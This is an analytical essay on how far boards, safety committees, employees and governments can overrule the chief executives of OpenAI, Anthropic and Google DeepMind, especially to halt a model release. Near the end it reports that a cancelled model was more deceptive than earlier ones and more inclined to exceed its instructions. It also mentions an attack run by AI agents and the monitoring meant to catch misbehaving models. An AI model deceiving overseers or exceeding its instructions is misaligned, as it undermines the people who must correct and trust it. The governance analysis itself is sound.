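The directors are independent of management but not of the founders. Doerr and Shriram have been directors since the late 1990s, when Google was a startup, and all seven keep their seats only as long as Page and Brin allow it. They would be risking those seats by acting, though this isn't evidence that they would refuse to.

To dismiss Pichai, the founders would need support from four of the seven independent directors, or three if Pichai took no part in the vote. If the directors refused, the founders could replace them. Because Pichai depends on the two founders' votes, his hold on his job is weaker than that of Amodei, who belongs to the group that controls most of Anthropic's general vote.

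Brin also influences DeepMind without going through the board. He has no executive title, but Cai's sources say he has been informally involved in training models and has used his position as co-founder to steer resources. In April 2026 he told hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster. One of his priorities is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. In November Kavukcuoglu credited this approach for much of the laboratory's recent progress (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). He may well have reached that view himself, but one of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing, and a laboratory head would have good reason to listen to someone with a quarter of the votes at the parent company.

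### Has anyone used these powers?

The clearest example of Google overruling the head of DeepMind is still its refusal in 2021 to give the laboratory independence.

In 2019 Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, lost most of his management duties there after employees complained that he bullied people. He went on leave and then moved to a policy job at Google, which he left in 2022. Being a founder did not protect him, and the decision was not reversed. But his case is weak evidence of whether Pichai could have done the same to Hassabis, because Suleyman ran only DeepMind's applied work and it is unclear how much of the decision came from Google and how much from DeepMind's own managers.

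The merger with Google Brain in April 2023 changed DeepMind much more, but Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* notes that Google put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. He supported the merger publicly and gained many more researchers. He may have privately regretted that DeepMind became more closely tied to Google's products, but he came out with a bigger job, so the merger is not a clear case of his boss overruling him.

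Hassabis's departure from the top job in August 2026 is harder to judge. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, reports that Hassabis wrote that he had decided to hand over his daily responsibilities, and that two people familiar with his thinking said nobody had pushed him out. They described him as a scientist who got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argues that the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day.

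A less reliable account, 新智元's *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026), repeats a claim by the outlet Pathfounders that Hassabis wanted to leave Google at the same time as Dean, and that managers persuaded him to stay as chair because they were worried about the share price. The claim comes from unnamed industry sources. If it is true, Google was trying to keep Hassabis rather than dismiss him.

It is reasonable to argue that Hassabis left under pressure. More than a year before Hassabis left, Pichai promoted Hassabis's deputy, who had Brin's support, and had the deputy report directly to Pichai. A chief executive who sees his work moving to someone else may resign before anyone asks him to. Messages between Pichai and Hassabis from early 2025 might show whether Hassabis wanted that promotion or merely accepted it. Without such evidence, his departure looks voluntary and doesn't count as a test of Pichai's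 power.

The history of Google's own chief executives doesn't include a clear dismissal either. Page gave up the job to Eric Schmidt in 2001, after investors pressed the founders to hire an experienced manager. That was a check on a founder, but it came three years before Google went public under a structure that gave the founders ten votes per share. Page took the job back in 2011. In 2015 he became chief executive of Alphabet, the new parent company, and handed Google to Pichai. He gave Pichai the Alphabet job too in 2019. The founders supported all three later changes, so none shows what would happen if the board acted against them.

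### Pressure from employees

Employees have changed at least one of Google's major decisions about AI. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and some resigned. That June Google said it would not renew its Maven contract, and it published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons.

The decision on Maven stood, but in February 2025 Google removed the promise from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new approach. It argued that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. Employees who opposed military work could no longer expect the head of DeepMind to take their side against Google.

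Employees had already had little success in 2024, when nearly 200 at DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end military access to the laboratory's technology. Three months later they had received no substantive answer, according to 新智元. Google also dismissed dozens of employees that spring after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

In 2025 around 300 of DeepMind's London employees reportedly sought to join a union, partly because Google had abandoned its promise about weapons. Google did not restore the promise. Employees also resigned over Google's April 2026 deal with the Pentagon, but the deal was still in place in August, when Axios described a "groundswell" of opposition among employees.

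Roughly 5 percent of the relevant workforce signed each letter (Google as a whole in 2018, DeepMind in 2024), so the share who signed doesn't explain why the first letter worked and the second failed. A better explanation is that Maven was a small contract that Google could easily give up. By 2024, Google was competing hard for government cloud business, and its leaders increasingly saw military work as legitimate. Employees seem to have had the most influence when management had little to lose by agreeing with them.

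None of these campaigns tried to remove Hassabis or Pichai, and none was nearly as large as the revolt at OpenAI, where more than nine in ten employees threatened to leave. A protest of that size might have less effect at DeepMind. OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff, whereas Alphabet had $120 billion in revenue in the last quarter it reported before Hassabis stepped aside, much of it from search advertising. Losing most of DeepMind's researchers would badly damage Google's position in AI, but the company would survive, and Page and Brin would still have their votes.

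## Stopping a model release against the chief executive's wish

Suppose one of the three companies has finished a model that can break into well-protected computer systems without human help. The chief executive wants to release it next week. The safety staff think its safeguards are too weak and want to stop the release, but they are not trying to get anyone dismissed.

Each company has published a safety framework for such disputes. It lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a threshold. The companies write these frameworks themselves and revise them often. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act lets the state seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework, but a company can usually change a rule it dislikes before breaking it.

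### OpenAI: Altman decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, has two thresholds. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model could open new ones. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. The model in this example would probably be Critical. One way a model can reach that level in cybersecurity is by finding unknown flaws in many hardened systems and building working attacks on them without human help.

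The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews the safeguards. It can recommend that management approve the release, run more tests or add protections, but Stokel-Walker reports that Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision. If the group objects, Altman can overrule it without breaking the framework.

The group's advice depends on the quality of the testing behind it. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, found less disagreement than the headlines suggested. Senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as cyber and biological risk separately, and OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. This lets Jain see all the objections to a release,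 but any she disagrees with may go no further.

OpenAI's second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, explains how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for both. But the company considers its original framework, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version, which could change who makes the decision.

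### The committee that can halt a release

The safety staff's best hope of stopping a release that Altman wants is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation. It began in May 2024 as an advisory body, with Bret Taylor as chair and Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman as the other members (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone joined in June. That September, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter replaced Taylor as chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now delay a launch over safety concerns until OpenAI had dealt with them.

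At that point the power came from OpenAI's own board, which could presumably have taken it back. In its October 2025 agreement with California, OpenAI promised the state that the committee would keep this power, and Delaware obtained the same terms. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had, according to Fortune (2025). That may understate the change, because the Foundation can no longer abolish the committee or move it to the business without breaking the agreements.

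The committee can require "mitigation measures", including a halt to a model's release. The Delaware Department of Justice points out that the committee can do so even if the model passes every threshold in OpenAI's framework. It could therefore stop a release because it found the rules too lax for that model, and Kolter would not have to show that Altman had broken a rule.

Altman could ask OpenAI Group's board to take his side, but the agreements also make it hard for the board to do so. *Not For Private Gain* notes that the agreements define safety and security issues to include everything the committee's members do and decide. On such issues the Group's directors may consider only the mission, so they could not defend the release by citing lost revenue.

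#### Members and votes

The committee had four members in late 2025: Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. All but Kolter also sat on the Group's board. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, so the committee now has five members if nobody has left.

If all five members vote, it takes three votes to halt a release. Kolter and Christiano, who have no seat on the Group's board, need to persuade one of the other three. Before Christiano joined, Kolter needed to persuade two of them. Christiano's appointment made a bigger difference here than on the Foundation's full board, where he has one of eleven votes.

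Altman has no vote on the committee. As a Foundation director he could try to change its membership, but he would need five other directors to agree. Replacing Kolter as chair would be particularly difficult, because the chair cannot be a director of the Group and Christiano is the only other Foundation director who qualifies.

It is less clear whether the Foundation's full board could reverse a halt. A Delaware board can often overrule its committees, but the agreements give the power to halt a release to the committee by name. Reversing a halt for commercial reasons would also give the attorneys general reason to intervene. *Not For Private Gain* argues that they could intervene even if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for such reasons.

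#### What the committee gets to know

Kolter may attend meetings of the Group's board and its committees, and he receives any additional information the directors get about safety and security. These rights are broad, but what he learns through them depends on what management tells the directors. If Altman overruled the Safety Advisory Group without telling the directors, Kolter might not learn of it from their meetings.

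Kolter has other ways to find out. The Preparedness Framework lets the committee review management's decisions and demand reports. The Foundation is also entitled to use the Group's models and talk to its employees, so Kolter could ask Jain's staff directly, or have outside experts test the model if the Foundation paid for the work. But he would first have to suspect a problem. No published rule appears to require the advisory group to tell the committee when Altman rejects its advice, though such a rule would be easy to write and would place little burden on OpenAI.

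A September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published might explain how quickly management must respond to the committee or how long a halt can last. The agreements say the committee's powers must be consistent with its practice before the recapitalization, and Not For Private Gain says this document probably describes those powers.

#### Models used only inside the company

A model can do damage before anyone releases it. Halting a release would not have stopped the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, because the agents ran on experimental models.

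The committee oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it deploys them. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee's remit covers safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". The committee's power to require mitigation measures could reasonably include ordering OpenAI to isolate a test environment, or to stop staff from using a model until it is fixed. However, the strongest measure the agreements name is halting a release. Altman's lawyers could argue that "up to and including" makes this the limit, and that the committee cannot shut down a model used only by employees. The broader reading seems better, since it would be odd to give a committee oversight of development and no means of enforcing it, but nobody appears to have tested either reading.

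OpenAI's staff have a narrower power. Under the monitoring rules that eWeek describes, an alert about a model's behavior stops the process involved unless safety and research teams confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. These rules might well have caught the Hugging Face attack early. But they deal with misbehaving models and would not help employees who think a well-behaved model is too dangerous to sell.

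### Anthropic: a veto that depends on the argument

The 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Under that version, the chief executive and this officer decided whether to deploy a model. They had to inform the board and the Trust before deploying it, but did not need permission from either.

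Anthropic's policy, rewritten in February 2026, now distinguishes a model's overall risk from its marginal risk, the danger it adds to a world where competitors already offer similar models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the Trust must now both approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk.

If Dario Amodei admits that the hacking model is dangerous but argues that OpenAI already sells one just as capable, he needs the trustees' approval. Two of the four trustees could presumably block the release by denying it a majority. The board is a weaker obstacle if the Trust's fourth board seat is still empty, because Amodei could break a three-to-three tie in his own favor, provided the tie-breaking rule survived the listing.

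This is the trustees' most direct known power over a release, because they can use it without acting through the directors they chose. But Amodei can avoid the special approval by arguing instead that the safeguards make the overall risk acceptable. Management writes the assessment that determines which procedure applies, so he could do this even if the safety staff strongly disagreed.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let the trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report, a document in which the company estimates the risks of its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees must also approve the company's choice of reviewers, and the company must brief them regularly. These changes partly make up for the shortage of AI safety specialists among the trustees. An outside review would not stop a release by itself, but it could give the trustees good reason to ask their directors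 to stop it.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but KSL does not mention that it has any power to halt a release. The committee may have this power, but Anthropic has not made that obvious. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement in the company's prospectus that management defer to the board on releases.

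The full board can still forbid a release by four votes out of seven, the same majority that could dismiss Amodei, so Liddell and Narasimhan would need two more directors to join them.

Employees who believe Amodei is breaking the policy can report it. In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded procedure for such reports, with protection against retaliation and a way to make informal inquiries. The procedure would help an employee who knew the company had skipped a required test more than one who thought Amodei had misjudged the results, because a bad judgment does not necessarily break the policy.

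Anthropic issued eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in 2026. Most of the changes were small, and some gave the Trust more power. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the February rewrite weakened an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic made a serious argument, common among critics of unilateral pauses, that the world might end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued. In this imagined dispute, however, safety staff have lost a rule they could have held Amodei to. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, which leaves the choice mostly to management.

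An earlier case shows the same weakness on a much smaller scale. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests. The change may have been sensible, but the management that missed the deadline also proposed the new one.

### Google DeepMind: councils inside the company

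Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework keeps the decision within Google. Under the 2025 versions, a model that reaches a dangerous capability level can become generally available only after an appropriate "corporate governance function" approves its safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The February 2025 version named three bodies that might review the company's plans for such a model:

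- the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council
- the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council
- the Google Trust and Compliance Council

On paper this is stricter than OpenAI's procedure, in which the internal group only advises. A council that rejected the safety case could hold up a release that Koray Kavukcuoglu wanted. But Google has published little about who sits on these councils, how they vote or what happens if two of them disagree. It is also unclear whether the Advanced Technology Review Council, which Google chose in 2021 to oversee DeepMind's work, still has a role.

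None of this would constrain Sundar Pichai much. Google's executives created the councils and can reorganize them, and Pichai outranks nearly everyone likely to serve on one. He could stop the model without a council if he agreed with the safety staff. If he agreed with Kavukcuoglu, the staff would need help from Alphabet's board, where six of the ten directors would have to vote to stop the release if all ten took part. The board's Risk and Compliance Committee could raise the matter, but it has no published power to halt a model.

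| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Safety staff and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety staff |
| Who decides | Altman or his designee | Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer under the 2025 policy; less clear now | One or more internal councils, subject to Pichai |
| Who must be told | The committee's chair hears what the Group's directors hear | The Trust, in regular briefings | Google aims to tell governments about some severe risks |
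| Who can stop it | Safety and Security Committee, or the Group's board | The board, and the Trust if the case rests on marginal risk | Pichai or Alphabet's board |

### Releases that were delayed or canceled

OpenAI has the longest public record of holding models back. Kolter testified that his committee formally asked for two delays and met no resistance. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee does more than listen to presentations, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if Altman refused to delay a release.

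The largest delay came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company had separate evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company then held back larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, while it tightened security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the main run on August 28. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with limits on access to the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's first model at the Critical level.

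The precautions were expensive, with the new monitoring alone adding roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored work needs, according to eWeek. *Path to Astra* describes the delay as the company's decision and does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have insisted on the delay, or approved a plan that management had already made.

Later that month OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), Jain said that the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Safety staff seem to have objected and won, but there is no sign that Altman wanted to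 release the model anyway. The case therefore shows that he listens to them at least some of the time, but not what they could do if he didn't.

In 2025 Altman himself announced an indefinite delay to a model that OpenAI planned to let anyone download. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports that a Chinese competitor had released a very large model hours earlier. Altman therefore chose to delay despite the competitive disadvantage to OpenAI.

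Mira Murati testified that Altman misled her about whether a model could skip internal review, though he denies being dishonest. Her testimony is still the clearest complaint about bypassing a safety body. If nobody asks a safety board to review a model, the board cannot object to it. Kolter's information rights would make bypassing review harder today, provided that the Group's directors heard about the model.

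There seems to be no public record of Anthropic's board, its safety and risk committee, the Trust or any of Google's councils stopping or delaying a release. At any of the three companies, the best evidence of a working check would be minutes of a vote against a release that management had requested. Even one such vote at OpenAI, followed by a delay that Altman had opposed, would show that its committee's power to halt releases works in practice.

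### When the government stepped in

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It used export controls, which normally restrict what American companies can supply to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

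The order against Anthropic is the strongest recorded case of an outsider overruling one of these companies on a release. The department did not need approval from Anthropic's board or trustees, and the founders could not use their shares to resist. It also acted on models that customers were already using, which is more disruptive than postponing a launch. No board or safety committee at the three companies is known to have done anything comparable.

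The GPT-5.6 case is harder to classify because OpenAI agreed to the government's request and may have thought the limits reasonable. But such a request is more difficult to refuse when the government has shown that it can take a competitor's best products off the market. By August, according to a White House official quoted by Axios, OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government that it would delay Astra.

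A June executive order set up a "voluntary framework" under which the government can examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis concludes that the framework works like licensing in practice. Outsiders have little evidence for judging this, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

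Jackson argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public, even when it decides well. The events of June support part of that argument by showing that a government can act quickly and that a company will comply. They also show why the criteria for stopping a model matter. Officials who do not publish their criteria could stop a model because it is dangerous or because they have quarreled with the company that made it, and they could decline to stop one that the safety staff had begged them to look at. In the imagined dispute, the staff would benefit from knowing which facts would persuade the Commerce Department, but the government has not told them.

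### Amodei's own delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. He wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

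The last of these measures deals with internal use, which OpenAI's agreement with California leaves unclear. The measure is modest, but it applies when the builders of a new model know least about the model and have the strongest reason to start using it.

The delay may not achieve much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller experiments and work at other companies continue in the meantime. Amodei could still be right to delay if Anthropic uses the extra weeks to find and fix a security problem it would otherwise have missed.

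The announcement is very weak evidence about checks on a chief executive. Amodei announced the decision himself, and nothing indicates that Anthropic's board or the Trust forced it on him. The delay shows that a chief executive can slow a leading laboratory when he wants to. There is also no public sign that Amodei would need the trustees' permission to start pretraining early or to decide that the filters are ready.
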